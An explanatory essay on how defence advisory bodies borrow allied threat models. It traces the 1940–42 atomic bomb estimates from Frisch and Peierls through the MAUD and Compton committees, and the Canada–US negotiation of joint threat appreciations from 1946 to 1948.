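# How government advisory bodies adopt allied threat models in defence planning

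## Advisory bodies, threat models and why governments borrow them

Defence planning means deciding which forces a state needs and finding the money for them. *Threat-based defence planning*, a comparative study by Borzillo, Dumas and colleagues for the Canadian military's operations command, divides it into strategic planning, which produces policies, and programmatic planning, which allocates resources. Both start from an idea of the threats a state faces, which governments sometimes get from others. Britain, Canada, the United States and the other members of NATO have long shared official assessments of what an adversary could do, and have often built forces based on the assessments they received. More recently, governments have also taken accounts of threats from AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

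A threat model is an account of who could attack, with what, by when, how likely the attack is and what damage would follow. An estimate is a written official judgement of an adversary's forces, plans or intentions; British and Canadian papers often call it an appreciation. The two overlap, but an estimate may give the number of an adversary's bombers without covering whether the adversary intends to use them. An advisory body is a committee or panel that assesses and recommends but does not decide.

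### The parts of a threat model

A threat model consists of an actor, a capability, an intention, a date and an amount of damage. Analysts judge likelihood mostly from the intention, which is usually the part with the weakest evidence. Outsiders can photograph or count signs of capability, such as factories, airfields and test explosions. Intention leaves fewer signs, and a leader can change it overnight.

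Changing one part of a threat model can change the whole plan. The US military used to size its forces to win two regional wars at once, against states such as Iran and North Korea. In the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon dropped that standard and planned to defeat a single near-peer, China or Russia, in a global war. Only the actor had changed, but Borzillo and colleagues point out that troops might now have to fight their way into contested areas, work without a safe rear and protect their supply lines, while exposed allies hold out until American forces arrive in strength. A force sized to fight Iran and North Korea at once is therefore not the force needed to fight China.

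### Who advises, and what they see

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee is a permanent body of officials that turns intelligence into agreed judgements. The Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, appoints its chair with the prime minister's approval. Adrian Bird, previously Chief of Defence Intelligence, was appointed in 2026, according to the government's announcement, *New Head of the Joint Intelligence Organisation Appointed*. His official biography, *Adrian Bird CB*, states that the chair answers to the prime minister for the committee's work and that the committee supports the National Security Council. Its staff at the Joint Intelligence Organisation write most of the drafts, and senior representatives from across government review and endorse them. The staff draw on secret intelligence, press reports, academics and "international partners", who supply allied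 estimates. Agreed assessments are partly negotiated, because the members are mostly serving officials whose departments must accept the result.

Scientific committees bring in people from outside government to judge what is technically possible. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science Expert Committee (DSEC)* sets out terms of reference that allow for up to 11 security-cleared members, who advise the ministry's chief scientific adviser and senior defence staff. The ministry told applicants for the chair that members serve in a personal capacity and that their clearance gives them access to sensitive material. According to ministry papers, their duties include helping the department identify emerging threats and reach scientific networks abroad.

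An older British body, the Defence Scientific Advisory Council, was set up in 1969 and had its origins in an advisory council of 1940. *DSAC Dstl after the Science Capability Review* (Delpy, 2016) gives its remit as all non-nuclear science of concern to the ministry. The Defence Secretary appointed its 9 to 12 members. The council reported to the Defence Secretary, who usually delegated the role to a junior minister. It looked for good generalists more than specialists in any one field.

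The United States rebuilt its equivalent this year. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board to merge, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The new board's charter asks for independent advice, but the secretary created the board and approves its members, who numbered 33 by the second round of appointments the Department of War announced. The board's May 2026 meeting was closed to the public, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

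A president, minister or legislature appoints an outside review panel to write a single report. Its members are usually former officials, officers, scientists or businesspeople, and they get access to secret papers. The best-known American example is the Gaither Committee, which President Eisenhower set up in 1957 to study a proposal for civil defence shelters. The committee went well beyond that brief and urged the National Security Council to build up missile forces as well. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) quotes its staff director, Jerome Wiesner, who drew a different lesson from the same work, that no defence could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war. Such panels disband after they report, so no member has the job of revising the threat model when better information arrives.

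### Named threats and ranges of capability

How much a borrowed threat estimate matters depends on how the borrowing government plans its forces. In threat-based planning, staffs identify a specific adversary, assess its present and future forces, and build what they need to defeat it. Western allies planned this way for most of the Cold War. In capability-based planning, staffs start with the tasks a government wants its forces to perform and look for the cheapest mix of forces that can do them against a variety of opponents. The Pentagon's 1997 defence review used 45 scenarios, one of them an attack by an unidentified regional power.

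Borzillo and colleagues see drawbacks in both approaches. A force built against one enemy may not suit any other, while a force built for everything is expensive and hard to explain to voters. Les Aspin, defence secretary early in the Clinton administration, resisted the move away from named threats because he thought Congress and the public would pay for a force only if they could see which enemy it was meant to fight.

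An ally's estimate matters more when planners prepare for a named threat, because the force requirement follows almost directly from the count. The number of enemy bombers, for example, largely determines how many interceptors a country buys, so if the ally has counted twice as many bombers as exist, the country will buy far too many interceptors. When planners use 45 scenarios, the same mistake distorts only one of them, although it can still do harm if they size the force to the worst case.

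Many countries imported capability-based planning itself. The George W. Bush administration officially adopted it in 2001, which, according to Borzillo and colleagues, led NATO and the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to do the same. Few governments now follow either method in its pure form. Australia kept the capability method in its 2020 documents but focused on its own region out of concern about China, which the documents never call a threat. NATO has moved further from the capability method. *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance* (Lapsley and Vandier, 2025), written by two senior NATO officials, explains that planners used to ask members for forces to suit a range of possible scenarios. They now ask members mainly to fill set roles in operational plans for collective defence, with Russia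 as the adversary.

### Four stages of adoption

"Adopting" a threat model can mean anything from filing it to buying aircraft because of it. Four stages keep these apart.

| Stage | What happens | What it leaves in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The ally's account reaches the advisory body | Covering letters, distribution lists, minutes |
| Endorsed | The government states the account as its own view in an official text | Approved estimates, white papers, published strategies |
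| Planned against | Staffs set force sizes, targets or doctrine by it | War plans, military requirements, capability targets |
| Funded | Ministers and legislators pay for the forces | Budgets, contracts |

The gap between the last two is easy to see in NATO. Its members agree what each should deliver and by when, but Lapsley and Vandier stress that NATO cannot make any of them raise taxes, spend on defence or conscript. All the allies had endorsed the threat assessment, yet in 2024 a third of them were still below the target of spending 2 percent of national income on defence, while the officials expected the new plans to push most members beyond 3 percent.

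Governments also do not always go through the stages in order. A defence ministry may already be buying a weapon when it receives an ally's estimate that justifies the purchase, and a committee can discuss a paper at length without any effect on policy. Researchers who study how policies spread find the same pattern elsewhere. Ideas pass between governments quickly and often but only occasionally become established in institutions.

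### Why a committee borrows

The most obvious reason governments borrow allied threat models is access to intelligence. The United States runs satellites, listening stations and human sources on a scale that none of its allies matches. An advisory committee in a smaller country can accept an American estimate, discount it or do without one, but it can seldom reproduce the estimate from scratch, because allies share conclusions more freely than the raw reports behind them.

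Governments also borrow threat models because allies that plan together need roughly the same picture of who would attack and in what strength. Under the NATO plans, for example, one ally would provide a corps for a particular stretch of territory and its neighbours would supply and support it. Canada and the United States, whose air forces guarded the same continent, negotiated joint estimates after 1946 for this reason.

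An advisory body that adopts the alliance's threat model also spares its ministers a dispute with allies, since disagreement about the threat soon becomes disagreement about what each member should contribute. Borzillo and colleagues expected that Washington's shift in focus to China and Russia would put pressure on allies to spend more and reshape their forces, and that some publics would resist because they judged the threat differently.

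Of these reasons, only access bears on whether the threat model is true. A committee that borrows a model to make joint plans work, or to stay on good terms with an ally, would have the same reason to borrow a wrong one.

### Epistemic communities and policy transfer

Two bodies of scholarship deal with how ideas of this kind cross borders, one of which starts from the experts. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging valid knowledge, and a policy project. This combination distinguishes them from an interest group, whose members may share an aim but have no common account of causes. Haas expected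 members of an epistemic community, unlike a lobby, to withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

This account predicts that officials will turn to such experts when they are uncertain, especially after a crisis has upset old habits. The experts are expected to take posts in advisory and regulatory bodies, and to keep their influence longer the more firmly they are established there. Governments with access to the same network should adopt similar policies. Haas also allowed that leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen and to share the blame if it fails.

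Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons. A group of American strategists and scientists, made up of several factions with some common ground, developed a theory of arms control without any nuclear war to learn from. The US government chose their ideas as its basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two powers signed the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. On this account, ideas spread far only after a government adopts them at home, and even an adversary can then adopt them.

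Some parts of a threat model fit the theory better than others. Haas wrote that officials seek information from these communities about physical and social processes that take expertise to understand, not guesses about others' intentions or the probability of single events. If he is right, expert networks should be good at passing the capability and damage parts of a threat model between countries, since a bomb's yield is the same everywhere, but should have much less to do with intention and likelihood. Much of the exchange on those two subjects is between intelligence officers and diplomats. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, which leaves these officers and diplomats understudied.

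Research on policy transfer, the use in one place of knowledge about policies or institutions from another, starts from the borrowing government. Benson and Jordan (2011) credit two British political scientists, David Dolowitz and David Marsh, with turning scattered work on the subject into a field. In a 1996 review, Dolowitz and Marsh asked who transfers what, from where, how willingly and how completely. Transfer may be voluntary or come under pressure from a stronger state, and it ranges from copying to loose inspiration. Governments can take over, among other things, goals, techniques, institutions, ideas and negative lessons, meaning mistakes to avoid. Haas would look for a shared network of experts, whereas this approach predicts that what a government adopts will depend on its motives and the lender's leverage, and that much of it will change during adoption.

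### Telling transmission from parallel judgement

Both accounts face the same difficulty, because two governments that watch the same adversary may reach the same view independently. Political scientists call the general version Galton's problem, meaning that countries are not independent observations. *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) uses the term "spurious diffusion" for the opposite mistake, where a pattern looks like copying but each government has responded to the same pressure. For instance, ageing populations have pushed many states towards pension reform at about the same time.

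Their model of policy change shows why the outcome alone cannot settle the matter. Let Uᵢ be the payoff to decision makers from the existing policy and m its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Uⱼ and n be the same quantities for the alternative. If C is the cost of finding and introducing the alternative, and p the probability that the attempt succeeds, a government changes policy when

nUⱼ − mUᵢ > C/p

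The same rule applies whether a government chooses independently or through diffusion, but in diffusion the values depend on what other governments have done. Braun and Gilardi had telecoms and health care in mind, but their model also applies to defence. An ally's threat estimate lowers C because the search is already done, and it may raise n because planners trust a force that meets a threat their ally has confirmed. An adversary's new bomber can also raise n without any ally being involved.

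Volden, Ting and Carpenter reached a similar result in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008) by comparing two versions of a model. In one, governments learn only from their own experience, and in the other they also learn from each other's. The two versions behave so alike that much of the accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Volden and colleagues suggest that researchers test for diffusion by looking at where the two versions differ.

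Alliances make it harder to tell borrowing from independent judgement, since states often ally because they already fear the same enemy. Spurious diffusion, as Braun and Gilardi note, assumes that a problem has a solution any sensible government would find. Two intelligence staffs might well conclude separately that an adversary is building bombers, but they are much less likely to arrive separately at the same wrong number for the same year. A shared error is therefore better evidence of transmission than a shared correct estimate.

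Haas recommended comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before and after its members arrived. The comparison between countries is hard to make among America's close allies, because nearly all of them receive American estimates. The comparison over time is more promising, since it focuses on what a committee believed just before it received the ally's paper. Researchers would need the committee's own drafts to establish that, and governments commonly keep intelligence drafts secret for decades.

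## How a threat model travels between allies: the atomic bomb, 1940–1942

The atomic bomb is one of the few cases in which historians can read the papers that record how a threat model passed between allies. Britain and the United States have released the scientists' original memorandum, the British committee's report, the American reviews and some of the notes between President Roosevelt and his chief scientific adviser, Vannevar Bush. The threat model went from two physicists in Birmingham to the White House in about nineteen months. Its numbers and the reason for building the bomb both changed on the way.

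### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugees from Nazi Germany, and Britain classed both as enemy aliens. They could work on nuclear physics because officials considered it less sensitive than radar, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, which they wrote in March 1940, described a bomb that would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the centre of a big city. The memorandum had a technical part for physicists and a shorter one for everyone else.

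When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, it can split the nucleus, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If enough of these split further nuclei, the reaction sustains itself. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for this to happen in a plain block of the metal. Several physicists had tried to overcome this by slowing the neutrons with water. Frisch and Peierls showed that a bomb using slow neutrons would burst its container after releasing about as much energy as ordinary explosive. They proposed separating out the rare isotope, uranium-235, in which they expected almost every collision with a fast neutron to cause fission.

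A sphere of uranium-235 produces neutrons throughout its volume and loses them through its surface, so below a certain size the reaction dies out. Frisch and Peierls put the critical radius r₀ at 0.8 times the mean free path λ, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus:

r₀ = 0.8λ, where λ = 1/(Nσ)

Here N is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ is the fission cross-section, the target area each nucleus presents to a neutron. With a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and σ = 10⁻²³ cm², λ is 2.6 cm and r₀ is 2.1 cm, which gives a critical mass of 600 grams. Frisch and Peierls suggested about a kilogram for a bomb.

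The modern value for a bare sphere is 46 kg, more than 70 times the 0.6 kg that Frisch and Peierls estimated. Nobody had measured the cross-section σ for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so they inferred it from theory. A note added to the text in 1994 calls their figure "a surprising slip" and puts the correct one at about a third of it. The critical radius is proportional to 1/σ and the mass to the cube of the radius, so a threefold error in σ becomes a 27-fold error in the mass. Correcting it raises the estimate to about 16 kg, which accounts for much of the gap.

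### The case for a counter-threat

Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss strategy, and then set out a strategic argument in a few paragraphs:

1. The relevant theory is all in print, so Germany may well be developing the bomb, and foreign governments would find it hard to tell.
2. No shelter could protect people from it on a large scale.
3. The best reply to a German bomb would therefore be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".
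4. Separating the uranium takes several months at best, so Britain would be too late if it waited until it knew that Germany had the bomb.
5. Britain should start production at once, even if it never means to attack with the weapon.

Frisch and Peierls gave no probability that Germany was working on a bomb. They thought it "quite possible" that nobody there had realised that separating uranium isotopes would allow one to be built, so they asked for the memorandum to be kept secret. Their argument requires only a real chance of a German bomb, because on their premises it would be so dangerous for Britain to face one without a bomb of its own.

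German scientists had seen the possibility of a bomb. From the spring of 1940 a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium, according to *The MAUD Report*, part of the US Department of Energy's official history of the bomb. In early 1942 an anonymous report to German Army Ordnance put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kg, as *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) recounts. Germany still ended the war without a bomb. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, did not believe the news of Hiroshima because he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. His colleague Otto Hahn reminded him that he used to speak of 50 kilograms. The physicist Hans Bethe concluded from the two-ton figure that Heisenberg could not have been working on a weapon. Frisch and Peierls were therefore right that Germany might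 pursue the bomb, but anyone who took their warning as a forecast was wrong. The Allies could not tell at the time whether Germany was pursuing one, and as late as June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that he did not know how far the Germans had got.

The claim that a German plant could escape notice rested on the small critical mass. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 tubes could separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing enough for a one-kilogram bomb would take ten days, but producing 46 kg would take well over a year. Real plants also had to be far larger than they supposed. Denis Rickett, a Cabinet official who worked on the British review of the project, said in an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that a separation plant would have been so large that German bombers could easily have hit it.

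Their view of shelters has held up better. In the technical part they said deep cellars or tunnels might be fairly safe from radiation if people could get clean air from outside the danger area, so they denied only that a government could protect a whole population. Jerome Wiesner, of the Gaither Committee, came to the same view of nuclear war in 1957.

The counter-threat was never tested, because Germany had no bomb to deter and surrendered before the United States had finished one. The argument also relied on Hitler holding back for fear of retaliation and on Britain being willing to retaliate. Frisch and Peierls themselves gave a reason to doubt Britain's willingness, warning that fallout would kill so many civilians that the bomb might be "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They did not explain how Britain could deter Germany with a weapon it might refuse to use.

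Frisch and Peierls were most wrong about time. Getting from their memorandum to a bomb took more than five years, not several months. The longer timescale strengthens their case for starting early, because a government loses more by waiting for proof when the weapon takes years to build.

### From Birmingham to the MAUD report

Mark Oliphant, who directed their work at Birmingham, sent the memorandum to Henry Tizard, chair of the government's committee on science and air defence. Tizard set up a group under the physicist George Thomson, which first met on 10 April 1940, according to Ptak (2008). It began as a subcommittee of Tizard's committee but soon became independent under the code name MAUD. Its members included Oliphant and two other leading nuclear physicists, James Chadwick and John Cockcroft. Official circles had been very sceptical of uranium as a weapon, but they took up the memorandum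 "with surprising rapidity", according to *The British Mission* by Fakley, a Ministry of Defence scientific adviser who drew on Margaret Gowing's official history.

The committee tested what it received by commissioning theory and experiments at four universities and at the chemical company ICI. Chadwick saw that the cross-section in the memorandum was far larger than the one the American physicist Merle Tuve had measured, so the memorandum's estimate of the critical mass had to be too small.

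In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb practicable. The weapon would contain about 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 and do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. The committee compared this damage to that caused by a munitions ship that exploded in Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917, where destruction was almost complete within three-quarters of a mile. A plant costing about £5 million could supply three bombs a month, and ICI estimated that material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

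These figures were still too low, but the conclusion held because it did not depend on an exact critical mass. The bomb had to be light enough for an aircraft to carry, and the committee expected the gun that fired the two pieces of uranium together to weigh up to a ton, so a few dozen extra kilograms of uranium made little difference. A heavier charge also makes a bigger explosion. The 46 kg figure is for a bare sphere, and a bomb needs less uranium if it has a casing that reflects escaping neutrons back. The committee judged it "most unlikely" that an error in the critical size would overturn its general conclusions.

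The estimates of cost and time did depend on the critical size, since a plant must run longer, or be larger, to separate more uranium. Frisch and Peierls had acknowledged that a larger critical size would make the technical difficulties worse. The low figure may have helped the project. Had the first estimate been 46 kg, a plant separating 100 grams a day would have needed 460 days to make one bomb's worth, and the bomb would have seemed much less likely to be ready for the war Britain was fighting.

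The report then went through the Ministry of Aircraft Production, a Cabinet scientific advisory committee under Lord Hankey, and the Chiefs of Staff. Hankey's committee took evidence for five days in September 1941. Rickett, its secretary, recalled that it found the bomb feasible and expected it to take two to five years. He said the committee recommended building it in North America, because a plant in Britain would strain war production and be open to air attack. By then, Fakley writes, unofficial lobbying had led Churchill to approve the project.

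The committee's doubts about building in Britain were sound. According to Andrew Brown, who has written on British-American nuclear cooperation, a year after the MAUD report Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled men for even a pilot plant. Britain could not act on the whole threat model alone, so it needed the United States to accept it.

### Why the report stalled in Washington

American officials already feared a German bomb. In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein prepared a letter warning Roosevelt of the danger, and the president's friend Alexander Sachs, an economist, delivered it that October. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017), Roosevelt understood the aim as making sure that the Nazis "don't blow us up". He appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National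 Bureau of Standards. Scientists in Britain and the United States had read the same published physics and drawn the same conclusion about Germany, so the Americans did not need to get this part of the threat model from the British.

Washington had no reason to believe that anyone could build a bomb in time to use it in the war. In June 1940 Bush became head of the new National Defense Research Committee, which took over Briggs's group. That autumn Tizard led a mission to Washington, where Cockcroft described the British work, and the two countries agreed to share results. But the Americans mostly wanted a controlled reaction to produce power. Bush's committee suspected that uranium would never yield a weapon, and American physicists had plenty of other war work.

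In April 1941 Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, which it assigned to a committee under the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton. In May the committee put bombs last of three possible uses of fission, after dropping radioactive material from aircraft and powering ships, and did not expect them before 1945. It assumed that a bomb would need material that slow neutrons could split, and treated separating uranium-235 as less urgent than experiments with ordinary uranium. The members knew that some British experts expected quicker results. They recommended six months of intensive research and warned against letting an enemy be the first to put fission to military use. The committee's second report, in July, disappointed Bush.

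A few days later Bush received the British case. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II* traces the channel to March 1941, when the chemist James Conant, Bush's deputy, led a mission to London and left behind a liaison office under an engineer, Frederick Hovde. In July that office forwarded a draft of the MAUD report to Bush. According to the Department of Energy's history, the draft was influential because it contained plans for producing a bomb and because Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all thought highly of the scientists behind it.

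The British had also sent their findings to Briggs but heard nothing back for weeks. Oliphant flew to Washington that summer to find out why. He discovered that Briggs, whom he described as "inarticulate and unimpressive", had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then took the case to Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist already impatient with the pace of American work, and through Lawrence it reached Bush.

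The museum gives Oliphant most of the credit for getting the report to Bush, but it also dates the report to March 1941, four months early. If the official history is right, Bush had read the draft before Oliphant arrived. Oliphant's visit probably mattered more for the people around Bush. American physicists who had not seen the British papers heard about them from a member of the committee that wrote them, and could then press the case themselves.

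Conant, who had argued for shelving uranium work until the war was over, was among those who changed their minds. In September 1941 he told fellow scientists, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014). By his own account, he changed his mind because there were now plans for a definite and highly effective weapon.

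### Compton's check and Roosevelt's decision

Bush asked Compton for a third report on specific technical questions about critical mass and destructive power, partly to verify the British results. Without waiting for it, he met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. He summarised the British findings, discussed how much a bomb would cost and how long it would take, and stressed how uncertain it all was. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but to go no further than research and development without a new presidential decision. Roosevelt limited policy discussions to a handful of people and asked Bush to draft a letter for approaching the British government "at the top". Roosevelt wrote to Churchill on 11 October.

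Compton's report followed on 6 November (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). His committee agreed with the British that the bomb was feasible, but was more cautious on nearly every number.

| | Uranium-235 needed | Explosive effect | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Critical mass 0.6 kg; about 1 kg for a bomb | 1,000 tons of dynamite | Several months at best to separate the uranium | "Not prohibitive" |
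| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | About 11 kg for a bomb | 1,800 tons of TNT | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | About £5 million for the separation plant |
| Compton's committee, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | About 30 tons of TNT per kilogram | Three or four years | $50–100 million for the separation plant, about $30 million for the rest |

The Americans estimated that an 11 kg bomb would do about as much damage as 340 tons of TNT, less than a fifth of the British estimate. The two sides disagreed over how much of the energy would go into blast. Compton's committee knew that the British physicist G. I. Taylor had reached a higher figure, but its members had not seen his calculation and could not judge it, so they kept their own. They had copies of the MAUD reports, according to Fakley, but evidently not of Taylor's calculation.

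Part of the check was independent. Compton and Enrico Fermi each calculated what share of the uranium would split before the bomb blew itself apart, and their results agreed well with those in a secret British paper by Maurice Pryce. Robert Oppenheimer's answer was about ten times larger. The committee had not received the details of his calculation, but supposed he had left something out. Neither country had enough separated uranium-235 to measure the cross-section properly. The Americans took values from 0.5 to about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ cm², and this uncertainty accounts for most of the range from 2 to 100 kg. The modern figure of 46 kg falls within that range. Like the MAUD Committee, the Americans thought the exact size was not of "major importance", because a larger bomb would do more damage.

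Roosevelt had approved only research in October, so the review could still have influenced whether he went on to production. Bush sent it to him on 27 November. According to Fakley, Roosevelt ordered an all-out programme on the basis of this report, but the standard history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, places the basic decision at the October meeting, four weeks before the review was complete. Churchill had also gone ahead without waiting for his reviewers.

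Roosevelt's written reply was a note to Bush that began "V. B. OK" and advised him to keep the report in his own safe. Official histories date it 19 January 1942, but Reed, a physicist who works on the project's records, thinks the handwritten month could be "Jun". On the microfilm the note comes straight after Bush's letter of 17 June 1942, which covered an $85 million plan for separation plants and a reactor. However, Roosevelt had already written "V.B. OK FDR" on that letter and would hardly have needed to send a second note two days later. Reed finds both dates plausible and thinks the choice matters little to the history of the project. The date matters here because, if the note was written in June, there is no written sign that Roosevelt approved Compton's report.

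Funding began in any case. After the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December, a conference called by Wallace approved the new organisation, and on 18 December the uranium committee gave Lawrence $400,000 for his separation method.

### Whether it was still about deterrence

Frisch and Peierls had wanted Britain to have a bomb so that Germany would not use one. The MAUD Committee mentioned Germany's efforts to obtain heavy water, a substance useful in nuclear research, and warned that the same line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". But it argued for building the bomb on the grounds that the weapon was "likely to lead to decisive results in the war", citing the concentrated destruction, the effect on morale and the saving in bomber sorties. It came closest to deterrence when it remarked that no nation would risk being caught without such a weapon in peacetime. Its case left aside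 the doubt about killing civilians. Most of the change in purpose had therefore happened in London, before the report went to Washington.

Compton's committee calculated that if 500,000 tons of ordinary bombs were needed to destroy Germany's military and industrial targets, 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235 would do the same job. It concluded that fission bombs might decide "military superiority" within a few years. It did not discuss what Germany might be building or how an American bomb would restrain Germany.

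The German threat remained a reason to hurry. Bush (1942), in *Bush-FDR Letter*, raised the possibility that the United States was already in a race with its enemies. A government has reason to start early whether it wants to deter a German bomb or to win a race for a decisive weapon. But if the enemy turns out to have no bomb, a government that wants only deterrence has no further reason to build its own, while one that wants a decisive weapon can carry on.

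Roosevelt's own view is harder to establish, since he kept no diary and seldom explained his reasoning. His remark to Sachs in 1939 was about protection from a German bomb. The official account of the October 1941 meeting covers feasibility, cost, time and uncertainty but does not mention deterrence, and the plan he approved in June 1942 did not indicate whether the weapon was meant for deterrence or attack. In June 1943 he wondered aloud to Bush how the Germans would behave if they believed they had a bomb on the way, and the two men briefly discussed using one against Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, recalled many years later that in December 1944 Roosevelt had asked whether a bomb could be ready soon for use against Germany.

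## How allies negotiate a single estimate: Canada and the United States, 1946–1952

Roosevelt could go ahead with the bomb even if British and American scientists disagreed about the size of an atomic explosion. After the war, Canada and the United States had less room to disagree because they meant to defend one continent under one plan. In December 1945 the Canadian cabinet approved a joint body of officers, the Military Cooperation Committee, to write a single description of the threat and then the plan, called the Basic Security Plan.

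### The American paper of 1946

Canada started with little intelligence of its own. Its Joint Intelligence Committee, founded in 1942, had spent the war mostly passing on British and American assessments. The American committee of the same name was far more productive. It completed 16 major estimates and 27 policy papers in eight weeks of 1945, according to Valero (2000), *The American Joint Intelligence Committee and Estimates of the Soviet Union, 1945-1947*.

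The Military Cooperation Committee first met in Washington in May 1946 and produced a joint appreciation. *A Third World War in the Making?*, a chapter of *The Next War*, a history of Canadian intelligence in the early Cold War, describes it as fundamentally an American military paper. Its drafters imagined a hostile power that overran Europe and then attacked North America, having learned that North American industry had decided two world wars. They assumed that an enemy could build an atomic bomb within three to five years. They did not name the enemy. When the Canadians wanted to discuss its intentions, the Americans refused, so the appreciation covered capability, dates and damage but not whether anyone was likely to attack.

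The Canadian Chiefs of Staff told ministers that they were "not in a position to offer useful comment" on the intelligence behind the paper. Their officers could check the American figures only against a little information from the Royal Air Force. They also had to explain to the prime minister in person that the enemy was the Soviet Union. Canada had still not approved the appreciation in September 1946, when an American officer on the two countries' Permanent Joint Board on Defence cited it as if both countries had agreed to it. He was pressing Canada on joint planning, air defence and American bases in Canada.

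Brooke Claxton, who soon became defence minister, warned the prime minister that November that the two staffs read the appreciation differently. The Americans expected the main attack to fall on North America, while the Canadians expected only a diversion there. Claxton thought plans based on the American reading would cost more than Canada could afford and give it "a Maginot line across the north". The cabinet decided to approve no defence plans without a truly agreed appreciation.

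The two intelligence committees tried to write a single estimate in May 1947. The Canadians brought a paper and wanted to discuss the prospects of a general war, but the Americans would discuss only the defence of the continent. The teams concluded that the 1946 text needed no substantive changes. Lester Pearson, the senior official at Canada's foreign ministry, the Department of External Affairs, persuaded the Chiefs of Staff not to accept this conclusion.

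### Two papers in 1948

In January 1948 the planners asked each intelligence committee for a list of changes to the 1946 appreciation. Canadian diplomats wanted to scrap the appreciation and start again. The planners withdrew their request and asked the two committees to revise the text together. To prepare, the Canadian committee wrote its own appreciation, JIC 3/48, dated 3 May 1948. Meanwhile the American committee revised the 1946 text alone, and the American planners proposed to base the new plan on that revision. *Agreed Intelligence*, the next chapter of the same history, describes several differences between the two papers.

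| | Canadian paper, JIC 3/48 | American draft |
|---|---|---|
| Could a direct attack impair North America's capacity to wage war? | No | Yes |
| Strength of an attack | At most 100 bombers against Seattle, Vancouver and Edmonton, for a very limited period | Drafters deleted the words "of limited strength" from the 1946 text |
| Airborne troops | Isolated landings of up to a few hundred men, with no resupply | Could seize bases in Canada, Alaska or Labrador and attack vital targets from them |
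| Method | Full reassessment | Amendments to the 1946 text |

The Canadians accepted that Soviet bombers on one-way missions might reach every industrial area on the continent. But they pointed to the shortage of bases in eastern Siberia and the difficulty of supplying them, and they knew of no intelligence that showed any growth in Soviet strength since 1946. In June they complained of an American tendency "to credit a potential enemy with greater capabilities than we consider reasonable".

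*Agreed Intelligence* suggests that the Americans had mainly failed to lower their estimate of the threat when the intelligence changed, rather than inflated it. This fits most of the American draft, but it does not explain why the drafters deleted "of limited strength", a change that made the threat look larger.

Control of the first draft mattered because, when two staffs amend an existing text, anyone who wants a change has to argue for it, and whatever nobody challenges stays in. The drafter also chooses the title, the assumptions and the questions to leave out. The Americans could exclude Soviet intentions in 1946 because they had drafted the paper, and a year later the Canadians still could not get the subject included.

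### From request to agreed paper

The two countries settled on a procedure in the second half of 1948:

1. The planners made a request. Meeting in Kingston, Ontario, in August, they asked the two intelligence committees for a single estimate by 1 October. They wanted to know when Soviet leaders might think themselves strong enough to attack, what strategy they would follow, and the "forms and scales" of attack to expect. This phrase later became the title of agreed papers such as *Forms and Scales of Soviet Attack against North America, 1 July 1951*.
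2. Each side wrote a draft. The American team brought a complete one to the first conference, in Washington from 27 September to 1 October, and expected agreement within days. The Canadians insisted on settling the title, the problem and the assumptions first. By their own account, this cured the Americans of treating them as mere commentators. Both teams brought drafts to the second conference, in Ottawa from 13 to 21 October.
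3. The teams merged the drafts section by section. They took the American text on ground, air and naval forces and on new weapons, and the Canadian text on the basic concept, Soviet capabilities and probable courses of action.
4. The committees reviewed the result, which in Canada also went to the Chiefs of Staff. Either country could send it back.
5. The planners used the approved estimate to revise the Basic Security Plan. The Canadian cabinet had required that any joint defence plan come to the government.

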